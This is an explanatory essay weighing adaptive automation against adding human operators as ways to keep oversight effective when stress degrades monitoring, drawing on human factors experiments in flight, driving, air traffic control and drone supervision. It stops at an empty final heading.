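# Adaptive automation or more operators: which preserves human oversight when stress makes monitoring fail

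## The question and the objection

Adaptive automation changes how work is divided between a machine and a person during a job, and the system itself triggers the change. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and engineers first proposed it for aircraft pilots in the mid-1970s. Its supporters offer it as a remedy for the poor monitoring that often occurs when people supervise automated systems under stress.

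A single operator in a control room is watching a process that mostly runs itself when a pump fails. Alarms follow, a colleague telephones with a question, and within a minute there are more readings to check than one person can get through. There are two obvious ways to change the arrangement. Automation can take over some tasks or return some to the operator, or a second operator can join the first. The automated remedy can easily seem backwards, because a moment of danger seems to call for more human involvement, and therefore more people.

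### Who or what changes the division of work

Most automation is static, meaning that the designer decides in advance which tasks the machine performs and this division doesn't change. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) contrasted this with adaptive automation. In their example, a pilot controls a process by hand while workload is moderate, and an automated subsystem takes over when workload peaks. The aim is to keep workload from becoming too low or too high. They acknowledged that they had very little evidence at the time that pilots could use such aids well.

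Adaptive automation is easily confused with adaptable automation, in which the operator, not the system, changes how much of the work the machine does. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) reviewed 14 empirical papers in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*. They distinguish the two by who decides on the change, but found that researchers do not apply this distinction consistently.

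Rouse, who proposed adaptive aiding in the 1970s, argued that the system would quite likely have to start the change itself, because the person who needs help is the one with too much to do (quoted in Prinzel, 2003, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*). Saghafian and colleagues report a matching risk for adaptable automation, where the operator chooses the level: the operator may see the need too late or be too busy to choose. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an older finding by Sinaiko that operators let the computer do most of the assignment work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. But some of the studies in the 2023 review found that operators turned to automation more as their workload rose.

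Bainbridge pointed out that nobody knew how much changes the operator did not order would confuse people, and that operators need time to shift from monitoring to controlling even when they freely choose the moment.

A trigger is the signal that sets off the change, and the literature describes five kinds. The simplest is a critical event. On warships with the AEGIS combat system, the commander sets rules before a fight. In one mode, the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft reaches a specified range, but an operator still presses the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the system also fires the missile. Such rules are easy to understand, but they don't account for how the operator is coping.

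Adaptive automation can be triggered by the operator's performance. In 1979 Chu and Rouse used the operator's backlog as the trigger. The computer began making decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if the autopilot was on. Other designs compare the operator's errors with a set standard. Prinzel reports Scerbo's complaint that such a system can only react, which means the operator has already slipped by the time it steps in.

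Physiological triggers might detect the decline earlier. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built a closed-loop system that used brainwave patterns as an index of how engaged a person was with a tracking task, and worked to regulate that engagement. Such a system depends on how well the index measures engagement. Designers can also model the operator beforehand, which avoids live measurement but is only as good as the theory behind the model. Hybrids combine these methods, for instance a critical event with a measurement of the pilot.

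### Too much to watch, and too little

Monitoring fails in two ways that look alike from outside. A signal appears and the operator does not respond.

In overload there is more to check than the operator can check, so some of it goes unchecked. Szalma and Teo (2012), in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, measured how steep the fall can be. They had 318 students watch two-digit numbers on a screen and press a key whenever the two digits were equal or one apart. Each student monitored one, two, four and eight positions in separate runs, at one of four rates between 8 and 20 events a minute. With one position at the slowest rate, students caught 95% of the signals. With eight positions at the fastest rate they caught 28%. The extra positions did most of the damage: eight of them at the slowest rate already brought detection down to 55%, while the fastest rate with a single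 position left it at 88%. (Signals also made up a smaller share of the events at the faster rates, so the effect of speed is not a pure one.)

At the fastest rate, students with four positions caught 63%. By a rough estimate, detection would have more than doubled if two people had split the eight positions and each had done as well. A machine that reliably took over four positions would have reduced the student's load by the same amount. On this kind of task, then, the two remedies look equal before accounting for the work of coordinating two people or checking the machine.

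Underload is the opposite problem. So little happens that the operator's attention drifts and they miss the rare failure. Bainbridge, drawing on Mackworth's vigilance studies, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Participants scored best in Szalma and Teo's easiest condition, but the researchers scored only nine minutes of each run, which was probably too short for boredom to set in. They also noted that direct evidence of strain from too little demand was still lacking for complex cognitive tasks.

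An overloaded operator needs to hand some work to a machine or a colleague, while a bored operator needs more to do. Adding a colleague may make boredom worse by halving the little work there is. It may also lead to social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a job when they share responsibility for it. Adaptive systems, as Saghafian and colleagues describe them, aim to address both overload and boredom by taking tasks from the operator when demand is high and returning them when demand is low, which is also meant to prevent the loss of skill.

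That is sensible if the system can identify which condition it is dealing with. A trigger based only on missed signals cannot do this, so it may give a task to someone who is missing signals because they already have too many tasks.

### What stress does to the checking

Researchers have never agreed on what stress is. In *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, Staal (2004) adopts McGrath's definition, which depends on how a person perceives a demand, their ability to cope with it, and the importance of coping. Control room designers would find it more useful to name the condition that strains the operator's capacity, such as heavy load, time pressure, noise or fatigue, because a remedy for one may not help with another.

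Under high stress, attention tends to narrow. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) describes perceptual tunnelling, in which a pilot fixes on one stimulus, such as a warning signal, and stops attending to other important tasks. It says this can also happen to entire crews, so a second person is not automatically a safeguard. According to *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review of research going back to the Second World War, stress can impair even experienced pilots and experts in other fields, and emergencies tend to demand procedures that pilots seldom practise.

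Operators also protect the main task by letting others slip. Parasuraman and colleagues note that pilots can reach very high performance, but with a high workload and perhaps by neglecting less critical tasks. Szalma and Teo take from Hockey the idea of a latent decrement, in which people maintain their performance only by trying harder, so effort and distress rise before results get worse. Checking the automation is easy to drop because it usually reveals no problem, so operators may have stopped checking some time before the main task visibly slips.

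### The objection

Bainbridge's paper already contains most of what is needed for an objection to adaptive automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, and must also monitor a machine that does the job better than the operator would.

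When the automation fails, this same person has to take over. But manual skill fades without use, and knowledge of the process develops only through use. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act at once on an alarm has no time to do this. Since something is probably wrong with the process, the operator ought to be more skilled than average and "less rather than more loaded".

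Now add a trigger that moves work about at moments of stress. One version of the objection concerns work that the automation takes away:

1. Stress peaks when something has gone wrong, which is also when a bad decision costs most.
2. An adaptive system responds to the rising demand by taking work from the operator.
3. An operator who does less of the work knows less about the situation and has less chance to judge it.
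4. So human judgement is thinnest when the stakes are highest.
5. If that judgement was the reason for having an operator, rising demand calls for more people and not for more automation.

The other version concerns work that the automation hands back:

1. An operator under stress stops monitoring well.
2. An adaptive system responds by returning a task, to draw the operator's attention back to the process.
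3. Any task takes capacity, and picking one up midway takes extra.
4. An overloaded operator has no capacity left.
5. So the returned task deepens the overload behind the failure. The missing capacity has to come from somebody else, which again means more people.

In 1994, Billings and Woods came close to arguing that adaptive automation takes authority away from the operator. In a passage that Prinzel quotes, they called adaptive automation, as it had been developed by then, "a potentially serious threat" to the authority a pilot needs to be responsible for a flight's safety. Arguing for a larger crew goes beyond the concern they raised in that passage.

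Bainbridge does not take that step either, and one of her remarks counts against it. She observed that if the monitor's only duty is to call a more experienced supervisor when something looks wrong, the supervisor may be out of practice too. She proposed alarms, simulator training, and perhaps a short spell of hands-on control in every shift. For failures that develop within a few seconds, which is too fast for extra people to help, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

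The weakest premise is probably that people know less when they do less of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues reviewed the available experiments and found mixed results. Wickens and Kessel had people either steer and monitor a system or only monitor it, and those who steered noticed a sudden change in its behaviour faster. In a sorting task, Fuld, Liu and Wickens found that people caught more errors when they believed a computer was doing the sorting, although they had already seen the same sequences once. Kibbe and Wilson found no difference in what people remembered from a cockpit display. The premise seems reasonable for jobs that resemble steering, but unsettled for others.

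### The reply: leave the person the judgement

The main reply to the taking-away version of the objection is that a system can take over much of the operator's work without taking over their judgement. Saghafian and colleagues single out the case where a secondary task interferes with the primary one. The automation takes the secondary task, and the operator keeps the primary one. Barnes and Grossman had sketched similar designs in 1985. In one, the system runs the steps that lead up to a decision and the pilot makes the decision. In another, the system handles the non-critical displays so that the pilot can concentrate on what matters most.

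Some early results support this. Ephrath and Young, whom Bainbridge cites, found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that overall control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Bainbridge took this to suggest that aiding works best at higher workloads. In a more telling study, Johannsen and Rouse asked pilots how deeply they planned ahead. In abnormal environmental conditions, pilots reported planning less with the autopilot on, presumably because it was dealing with the conditions. In an emergency with the aircraft itself, they reported planning more, and the suggested reason is that the autopilot had freed them from the flying. These are only the pilots' own reports, but they suggest that the autopilot left more room for human judgement when it took over routine work than when it handled the problem itself.

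Automating an operator's chores does not always make oversight easier. Prinzel describes what Wiener called clumsy automation, which reduces the workload when it is already light and adds to it when the crew is busiest. For example, a co-pilot has to reprogram the flight computer for a new descent path just when he should be looking out for other aircraft. Automation can also remove a chance to spot problems. Bainbridge noted that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at while controlling, so automating the control removes that incidental checking. Automation may also fail to help if operators feel they must verify its output. In a study that Ephrath reported, the system performed worse with computer aiding because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

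As it stands, this reply doesn't answer the version of the objection about handing tasks back. Answering that version would require a trigger that returns tasks only to an operator who has the capacity to handle them.

### When oversight is effective

Counting tasks will not settle whether an operator still has the judgement that matters. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a better test. Their subject is high-risk AI, where laws and guidelines ask for "effective" or "meaningful" oversight (they treat the words as synonyms), but the test fits a control room just as well. On their account a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

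- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with suitable regard for other interests.

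The first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

Stress affects self-control, epistemic access and causal power unevenly. Sterz and colleagues count very dull work as a threat to self-control; for example, someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be unable to help daydreaming. Exhaustion harms both self-control and epistemic access. Time pressure harms epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, as when an operator has only a split second to override an output. In these terms, automation that takes work away mainly puts the operator's epistemic access at risk. Automation that hands work back to an overloaded operator gives causal power to someone who lacks the knowledge or attention to use it.

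They define the conditions for one person, for simplicity, and say that the related notion of responsibility could extend to groups. Suppose one person at the desk understands the fault and another has the authority to shut the process down. Together they have what oversight requires, but neither is an effective overseer until one communicates with the other.

### What an added person may supply

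"More people" is therefore too vague a conclusion. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise the assumption that designers can simply swap a person for a machine. Substitution works, they argue, only when the parts do not interact, and people and machines in a control room interact all the time. The same applies to adding a colleague, who brings more than one extra unit of attention and also has drawbacks. A better question is what exactly the newcomer would supply. There are three possibilities, and in practice a newcomer may supply one without the others.

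The most obvious benefit of adding an operator is spare capacity, since another pair of eyes and hands means nobody has to watch eight displays. It is also the benefit a machine can most easily provide instead. A new operator must first learn the state of the process, often from someone who has no time to explain it, and both must know who is doing what. Enstrom and Rouse made this last point about computers, and Bainbridge remarked that without such knowledge the same problems arise as in human teams with no clear allocation of responsibility.

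Safety engineers speak of human redundancy when two or more people check the same thing so that one may catch what another misses. Its value depends on them not making the same mistake, so a second person who has already heard the first one's diagnosis is a weaker check than one who comes to the readings fresh. Sterz and colleagues describe this effect for machine outputs, where people who have already seen the system's answer notice the information that agrees with it. Even a trained colleague in the next seat may not be checking much. Wiener observed that pilots in automated cockpits have physical difficulty seeing what the other is doing. Prinzel cites a figure from Sears, who in 1986 attributed 26% of aviation accidents to inadequate cross-checking by the second crew member.

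An added person may also have authority to intervene, whether or not they supply capacity or a check. A trainee who spots the fault but may not touch the controls depends on someone else to act. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Those managers used their authority to keep the process automated and, as far as the account goes, read no extra dials and gave no second opinion.

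## Handing control back to the operator, or taking it away

Researchers have tried both handing control to the operator and taking it away, the two moves criticized in the objection. In a flight simulation, people monitored an automated task better after doing it by hand for a while. In a driving simulation, giving distracted people the steering made things worse, and taking it from them helped. The two results are compatible because the participants had stopped monitoring for different reasons.

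### Ten minutes by hand

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether handing a task back to a person could restore their monitoring. In three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, participants did a tracking task, which resembles steering, and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine readings. The automation sometimes missed an engine malfunction, which the participant was supposed to catch.

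In one group, every participant took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, regardless of performance. The researchers called this trigger model-based because it relied on a prediction that monitoring would be poor by then. In a second group, the trigger was performance-based, and participants got the task back at the same point only if they had caught too few failures. In the control group, the automation kept the engine task throughout.

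All groups caught few failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, the automation resumed the engine task, and both adaptive groups then caught significantly more of its failures.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of conference papers from a US Navy research programme, includes an earlier account of the same design. Eighteen non-pilots took part, and the performance-based trigger returned the task to anyone who had caught less than 57% of the failures. Detection averaged about 35% before the manual block. In the first ten minutes after it, the adaptive groups caught about 60% of failures and the control group about 30%. Experienced pilots tested with the model-based trigger also improved, from a higher starting level.

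The two triggers did about equally well, but this comparison is a weak test of which is better. Average detection was 35%, so most people in the performance-based group probably fell below the 57% mark, and the two groups would have received nearly the same treatment. The groups were also very small.

### Why the manual block helped

In another experiment in the same collection, people caught over 75% of engine malfunctions when they did the task by hand, but about 32% when they were backing up automation. The drop was apparent after about 20 minutes. Pilots' detection rate fell less, from about 70% to 55%. The decline was worse when people had other manual tasks to perform, so simple boredom doesn't explain it. They were moderately busy with those tasks and neglected the one that seemed to run itself.

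During the manual block, the adaptive groups ran all three tasks by hand and caught many more malfunctions than they had while the automation was helping. They had enough capacity to monitor the engine readings but had stopped using it for that, and handing the task back made them check the readings again.

This is good evidence for more human involvement when a monitor's attention has lapsed, but poor evidence for adding people, because the extra involvement came from the existing operator. An added colleague might also have caught the failures, but the improvement occurred without one.

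The result also does not show that returning a task would help someone who is overloaded. The simulation did not become harder at the handover, and there was no emergency. People had the capacity for a third manual task, which the overloaded operator in the objection lacks.

Another experiment in Morrison's collection supports this reading. Twenty-four non-pilots did every task manually for ten minutes, then had one task automated for ten minutes, then did everything manually for another ten. They did better on the other tasks while one was automated. When that task came back, they performed no worse than in the first manual block, and on average slightly better. At that level of demand, a person could give up a task and take it back with little loss of performance. The experiment didn't test how far demand could rise before that stopped being true.

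### How long the benefit lasts

The improvement in monitoring faded. According to one summary in the Navy collection, detection returned to about its original level after the manual block, then declined at essentially the same rate as before. If so, the block delays the decline without slowing it. In a follow-up, researchers therefore gave people the engine task twice, once in the second session and once in the third. Detection improved after each block, and the researchers concluded that regularly returning the task to people could keep monitoring performance up for long periods.

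*Effect of Repeated Function Allocation and Reliability on Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007) later reported less encouraging results. The study divided 54 students equally between an experimental and a control group, with automation that was 30%, 60% or 90% reliable. The experimental group repeatedly took manual control for only five minutes, with about 20 minutes of automation between blocks. Students detected more malfunctions and responded faster while they had manual control, but the benefit did not carry over once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the carry-over may be fragile. With nine students in each combination of group and reliability, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect.

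Every switch between manual and automatic control harms performance, which is a drawback of handing the task back more often when the benefit fades. In a further experiment in Morrison's collection, a computer could take over the tracking task for two minutes at a time, at moments chosen sometimes by the participant and sometimes by the system. Participants made or received between three and ten switches in a 20-minute session, and they performed worse the more switches there were. The harm seemed smaller when they chose the moment themselves. These analyses were preliminary, but Hancock (2013), in *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance*, also considers the harm from handovers to be what makes cycling between manual and automatic control a problem in the long run.

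Giving back only part of a task may be worse than giving back all of it. Gluckman and colleagues, also in the Navy collection, split the engine-monitoring task so that the person and the automation each handled some of the malfunctions. The person had to notice a signal and then work out whose job it was to respond. According to the programme's guidelines, splitting this kind of simple monitoring task raises workload and leaves people with relatively poor awareness of what the automation is doing.

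### The distracted driver

The second experiment compared the two directions. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive Automation*, had 31 people drive a simulated car along a quiet two-lane road at a constant 70 km/h. They only had to steer. Six times during each drive, they heard a beep and had to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel, using their right hand and looking at the task. The experimenter scored how well and how quickly they did it, although they were told that staying in the middle of the lane came first.

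An eye tracker supplied the trigger. If a driver looked away from the screen for more than 1.5 seconds, the steering changed hands, and it changed back after the driver had spent about 4.5 seconds looking at the road. Every participant drove in three conditions, in varying order:

- Manual: the driver steered all the time.
- Backup: the driver normally steered, and the automation took over when the driver looked away.
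- Forced: the automation normally steered, and the driver got the steering back on looking away.

The Forced condition resembles what car makers were doing, although it looks perverse. Cabrall and colleagues had looked at 2017 models with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, and found that the cars commonly responded to an inattentive driver by handing back control. This is meant to stop drivers from relying too much on the automation.

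The table gives the results. The figures are medians, except for the share of time and the preferences.

| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with automated steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre, whole drive | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average distance while the driver was steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
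| Self-reported workload, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Score for changing the CD, out of 10 | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
| Participants who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

Forced has the best average lane position over the whole drive, but that average is misleading because the automation kept the car in the middle of the lane for three quarters of the time. When drivers in the Forced condition had the steering, they strayed further than drivers who had steered all along. The lane was 5 metres wide, so a car whose middle is 2.5 metres from the centre is straddling the line. At their worst moment, typical drivers in the Manual condition just about reached that point, and typical drivers in the Forced condition went well past it. That difference fell short of the study's strict significance level, but Backup was clearly better than either.

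This is close to the situation in the second version of the objection. Drivers in the Forced condition had little to do until the beep, when they had to change a CD. A second or two after they started, they had to steer the car as well. They could not look at the road and the CD player at once, and the return of steering went badly, as the objection predicts.

However, the help came from more automation, not another person. The Backup system stepped in after a second and a half. A passenger with a second steering wheel might have done as well, but only by watching the road continuously. A colleague would likewise have to be monitoring already to catch such a short lapse.

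### What the driving result leaves out

The biggest caveat is that the automated steering never failed. Cabrall and colleagues think Backup kept workload reasonable partly because the steering was fully reliable and so needed no attention from the driver. In the seconds after the beep, drivers were more likely to look away from the road in the Backup condition than in the other two, presumably because they trusted the car to take over. Steering that sometimes fails could fail in those seconds, while no one is watching the road. The researchers suggest that even imperfect automation may be better than a driver who isn't looking. That may well be true at some failure rates, but we can't tell which from a simulation with no failures.

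Some of the harm in the Forced condition also came from how the system handed over the steering. While the automation drove, the physical steering wheel was disconnected and could end up off-centre. When the driver got control, the car's steering jumped to match the wheel's position. A smoother handover would probably have produced smaller errors, but it wouldn't have helped the driver watch more things at once.

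The drives were short, at under six minutes each. If handing control back is meant to teach drivers to keep looking at the road, they may need longer than that to learn it. They showed no sign of learning it in the experiment, where drivers in the Forced condition looked away slightly more than those in the Manual condition. There was also no traffic and no penalty for leaving the lane, while the CD task earned points, so people may have neglected the road more than they would in a real car.

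### When the automation fails and the task comes back

Backup automation helps a busy operator by taking over tasks, but only while it works. When it fails, the operator gets the task back without warning.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues on the effects of the degree of automation. The degree is higher when a system does more of the work, and when it handles later stages such as deciding and acting rather than only gathering information. As the degree of automation rose, workload fell and routine performance improved. But people's situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) got worse, and so did their performance when they had to take over after a failure. This tendency, which researchers call the lumberjack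 effect after the saying that taller trees fall harder, has known exceptions.

Griffiths and colleagues then ran their own test with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control job. The students had to spot pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other. For half the students, a lower degree of automation highlighted every pair at the same height on converging paths, and the student judged which were real conflicts and resolved them. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both systems handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed six, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

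Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. Twelve seconds is a long time when a car is leaving its lane, but in many control rooms nobody would notice the delay. More automation was expected to reduce workload, but the students who had it reported only slightly less, and the difference could have been due to chance.

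The study mainly examined who recovers well. Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the missed conflict when their workload before a failure was one point above their own average, and 1.40 times less likely when their fatigue was. Students who were more tired than the rest of the group also did somewhat worse. But students who reported a high workload all the time were no less likely, overall, to catch the missed conflicts, so for workload it was the change within a person that mattered.

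By contrast, when students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict it had missed. The researchers suggest this makes sense if the students' trust had risen because they had learned to predict what the automation would do, rather than because they had become complacent.

These results need some caution. The same team had tested the condition with more automation in 2022, and most of their findings about the students' states did not replicate. In that earlier study, workload had no effect on recovery and rising trust slowed people down. The participants were students who reported their own states.

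Still, the people who missed the conflicts were under more strain than usual, whereas a common explanation of poor recovery is that automation leaves people with too little to do and they stop paying attention. If an adaptive system takes a task from operators because they are overloaded, and then fails while they are still overloaded, it returns the task when they are least likely to cope with it. Relieving operators this way works only if the automation is reliable during the busy period. When it isn't, someone with spare capacity has to be there to take over the task, so the argument for another person holds in this case.

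### Telling a lapse from an overload

In both the flight and driving experiments, the researchers decided in advance whether the system would hand control back or take it away, so neither experiment tested a system that had to choose. In the flight simulation, the triggers could only hand the task back, which was right because the participants had capacity to spare. In the driving experiment, each condition had a single response to a driver who looked away, and drivers nearly always looked away because of the CD player. Outside a laboratory the reasons vary, and the response that helps with one is harmful with another.

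The signals these systems used don't show why an operator's attention lapsed. Any trigger based on missed signals, such as the 57% mark, has this weakness, and so does an eye tracker. If the tracker is set to respond when a driver looks away for 1.5 seconds, it responds the same way to a bored driver gazing out of the window and a busy one reaching for something. It may also miss some distracted drivers, since a few participants in the driving study glanced back and forth so quickly that they never set off the trigger.

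Adding a measure of performance on the operator's main task would be of limited help, because people under strain protect that task first. For a while, an overloaded operator and an inattentive one may both fly well and miss failures.

The operator's own account could fill part of the gap. Hilburn and colleagues, in Morrison's collection, note that when people have too little to do, their reports tend to show it before their performance does. They suggested letting the operator decide about automation when workload is low and the machine decide when it is high, but had not tried it. Griffiths and colleagues found that changes from a person's own normal level predicted recovery, so a system would need to know what is normal for each operator. Stopping work every three minutes to ask would be impractical in a real control room. Griffiths and colleagues consider heart rate and eye movements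 worth pursuing, but acknowledge doubts about whether such measures reliably track a person's state.

*Teaming with Technology*, Johnson's meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that adaptive automation reliably lowered workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These results are averages, so they can't show whether a particular system moved work in the right direction, toward or away from a particular operator.

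*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* describes the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a proper range, so the system must detect whether the operator is closer to overload or underload. If it misclassifies an overloaded operator as underloaded, it will hand over another task, leaving the operator in the same position as the drivers in the Forced condition, who were given back the steering while they had one hand on the CD player.

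## Adaptive automation under noise and heavy load

The flight simulation and the driving experiment put people under little lasting strain. Other researchers have deliberately strained operators, with noise or more tasks than one person could keep up with, and compared different kinds of automation. Giving the machine more of the work usually helped. The evidence is more mixed on whether a system should decide when to take on more work by watching for the operator's mistakes.

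### Four hours of noise and quiet

In 2011 Sauer and colleagues published an experiment on operators who set the level of automation themselves. Sixty people trained for four hours on AutoCAMS, a simulation of a highly automated process-control job, and then worked on it for another four hours, in noise and in quiet. The system gave one group a free choice, prompted a second to choose, and required a third to choose.

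Sauer and colleagues concluded that all three arrangements reduced the effects of noise, partly because operators chose more automation when it was noisy. Forced choice had a marginal advantage.

Operators in this experiment turned to automation under noise, which bears on the old disagreement about whether people under pressure turn to automation or override it. But noise makes a job harder without adding tasks, so these operators still had time to choose, and the noise result doesn't test Rouse's worry about operators with too much to do. The experiment also had no group with a fixed level of automation, so it is hard to tell how much worse the noise would have been for people with no choice.

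A second experiment, published in 2012, compared three ways of controlling changes in automation. Thirty-six people trained for three hours and then worked for four, as in the first experiment. Events in the process triggered the changes for one group, and the operator's own performance triggered them for another. The third group controlled the automation themselves.

No group performed clearly better than the others. The people who controlled the automation managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups.

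### Help that arrives because the operator is failing

The last result is a problem for adaptive automation. People who had a performance trigger felt worse and did no better, even though this kind of trigger seems the best suited to their needs, since it turns the automation on only when they aren't coping.

Loss of control probably doesn't fully explain this effect, because the event trigger also changed the automation without asking operators, yet didn't produce it. Operators can see an event coming, or at least recognise it afterwards as the reason for the change, but they usually can't see their own performance dropping below a threshold. They also learn from each performance-triggered intervention that they have slipped. These explanations are guesses, and with about twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in performance too.

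When operators perform equally well but under more strain, the strain may be an early sign of decline, as in Hockey's latent decrement. It might not matter in a four-hour session, but over a longer shift tired and anxious operators would probably pay less attention. A system that intervenes when the operator is failing could then cause more of those failures.

A colleague who took over only when the operator made mistakes might well be just as unsettling. Sauer and colleagues didn't test that, so their result is a reason to prefer other triggers or let the operator choose, but not yet a reason to prefer another person to adaptive automation.

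### Supervising a drone and a robot vehicle

The most detailed results under heavy load come from a simulated reconnaissance mission. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had 16 young adults supervise a drone and a robot ground vehicle for five minutes at a time. Each participant had four jobs:

- Targets: the drone found 20 possible targets. The participant had six seconds to zoom in on each one and label it as enemy or unknown.
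- Route: the ground vehicle stopped seven times and waited for the participant to look through its camera and send it onward or around an obstacle.
- Radio: the participant acknowledged their own call sign and ignored others, and also answered questions such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector.
- Map: eight times, an icon on the map jumped by two grid squares. The participant pressed the space bar on noticing it.

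At the end they had to pick the best route for a platoon, so they couldn't label the targets and forget about them.

A preliminary experiment tested this combination on 16 other people without automation. They noticed only 13% of the jumps that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing, and 35% of the other jumps. Detection of these other jumps fell from 42% to 28% when the drone found 20 targets instead of 10.

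In the main experiment, automated target recognition could take over the labelling halfway through the mission. It never did so in the manual condition and always did in the fixed condition. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four jumps.

The results in the table are from the second half of the mission, except the workload ratings, which participants gave at the end for the whole mission.

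| | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps on the map noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Self-reported workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The questions measured situation awareness. These participants did less of the work and knew roughly twice as much about the situation, contrary to the objection's assumption that people become less aware when they do less. Labelling targets had evidently been keeping them from following the battle.

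However, participants knew what the map showed, and by then the machine was filling in part of it. If target recognition had mislabelled a farm truck as a tank, a participant who had followed the map closely would have confidently given the wrong answer. Parasuraman and colleagues didn't score target identification after the machine took it over, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have caught such an error.

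On a real mission, labelling targets may be central to the operator's role, because it requires judging who is an enemy. In the simulation it was a chore, since a red triangle meant an enemy and a yellow one meant unknown.

### Did the trigger make the difference?

The gap between the manual condition and the other two is easy to believe, but the adaptive condition's lead over the fixed one is much harder to explain.

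Each of the 16 participants completed four adaptive missions. When the load was high, every participant fell below the mark, so everyone got the automation at the same moment as in the fixed condition. When the load was low, the automation stayed off for three people the first time and one the second time. Participants therefore received the same help at the same time as in the fixed condition in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, yet they noticed 58% of the jumps in the adaptive condition, compared with 43% in the fixed condition. Such a small difference in treatment shouldn't produce such a large difference in results. The difference in results may be due to chance or something in the procedure.

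Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that the adaptive condition would help most under high load, but they did not find this either. In their high-load missions, the participant's own call sign made up 4 of the 20 calls instead of 16, which demands more vigilance but fewer responses.

They also argue that the trigger evens out differences between people. In the low-load missions, the 13 participants who got help caught up with the three who hadn't needed it. But four jumps decided who was in which group, so some of the three had probably been lucky and would have done worse later anyway.

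The experiment is therefore good evidence for taking a task from an overloaded person, but it only weakly supports using the person's performance to decide when to do so. In the 1996 engine-monitoring experiment, a similar trigger moved work to the person instead.

The low workload ratings seem to conflict with those of Sauer and colleagues, whose participants found the performance trigger the most tiring. But a reconnaissance mission had at most one change, which always brought relief and lasted until the end, while a four-hour session leaves room for many more. The comparisons also differed. Sauer and colleagues compared the performance trigger with other ways of varying the automation, while the vehicle experiment compared it with a change at a fixed moment and with no automation.

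### Which part of the work to take

Automation can also reduce an operator's total workload without relieving the kind of work that is overloading them. Looking, listening and acting draw on partly separate mental resources, so an operator with too much to watch may benefit little from a machine that takes over manual tasks.

Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, tested this with a simulated ground vehicle whose operator had a lot to look at. Some participants got a sound that alerted them to things they needed to see, while others got a driving aid, which took over a part of the job that wasn't very demanding. Each aid had a fixed version and an adaptive one that varied with the demands of the task.

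People with the alerts performed better and worried less, but they also reported more time pressure and effort. The added strain is reasonable if the alerts led them to deal with things they would otherwise have missed. Workload ratings alone are therefore a poor way to choose between kinds of help, because the more demanding aid was the one that improved performance.

The sound showed the operator where to look without taking over any decisions. A colleague can also do this with relatively little effort. In a job like this one, a second person who called out what had appeared might help more than one who took over the controls.

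### The cost of switching

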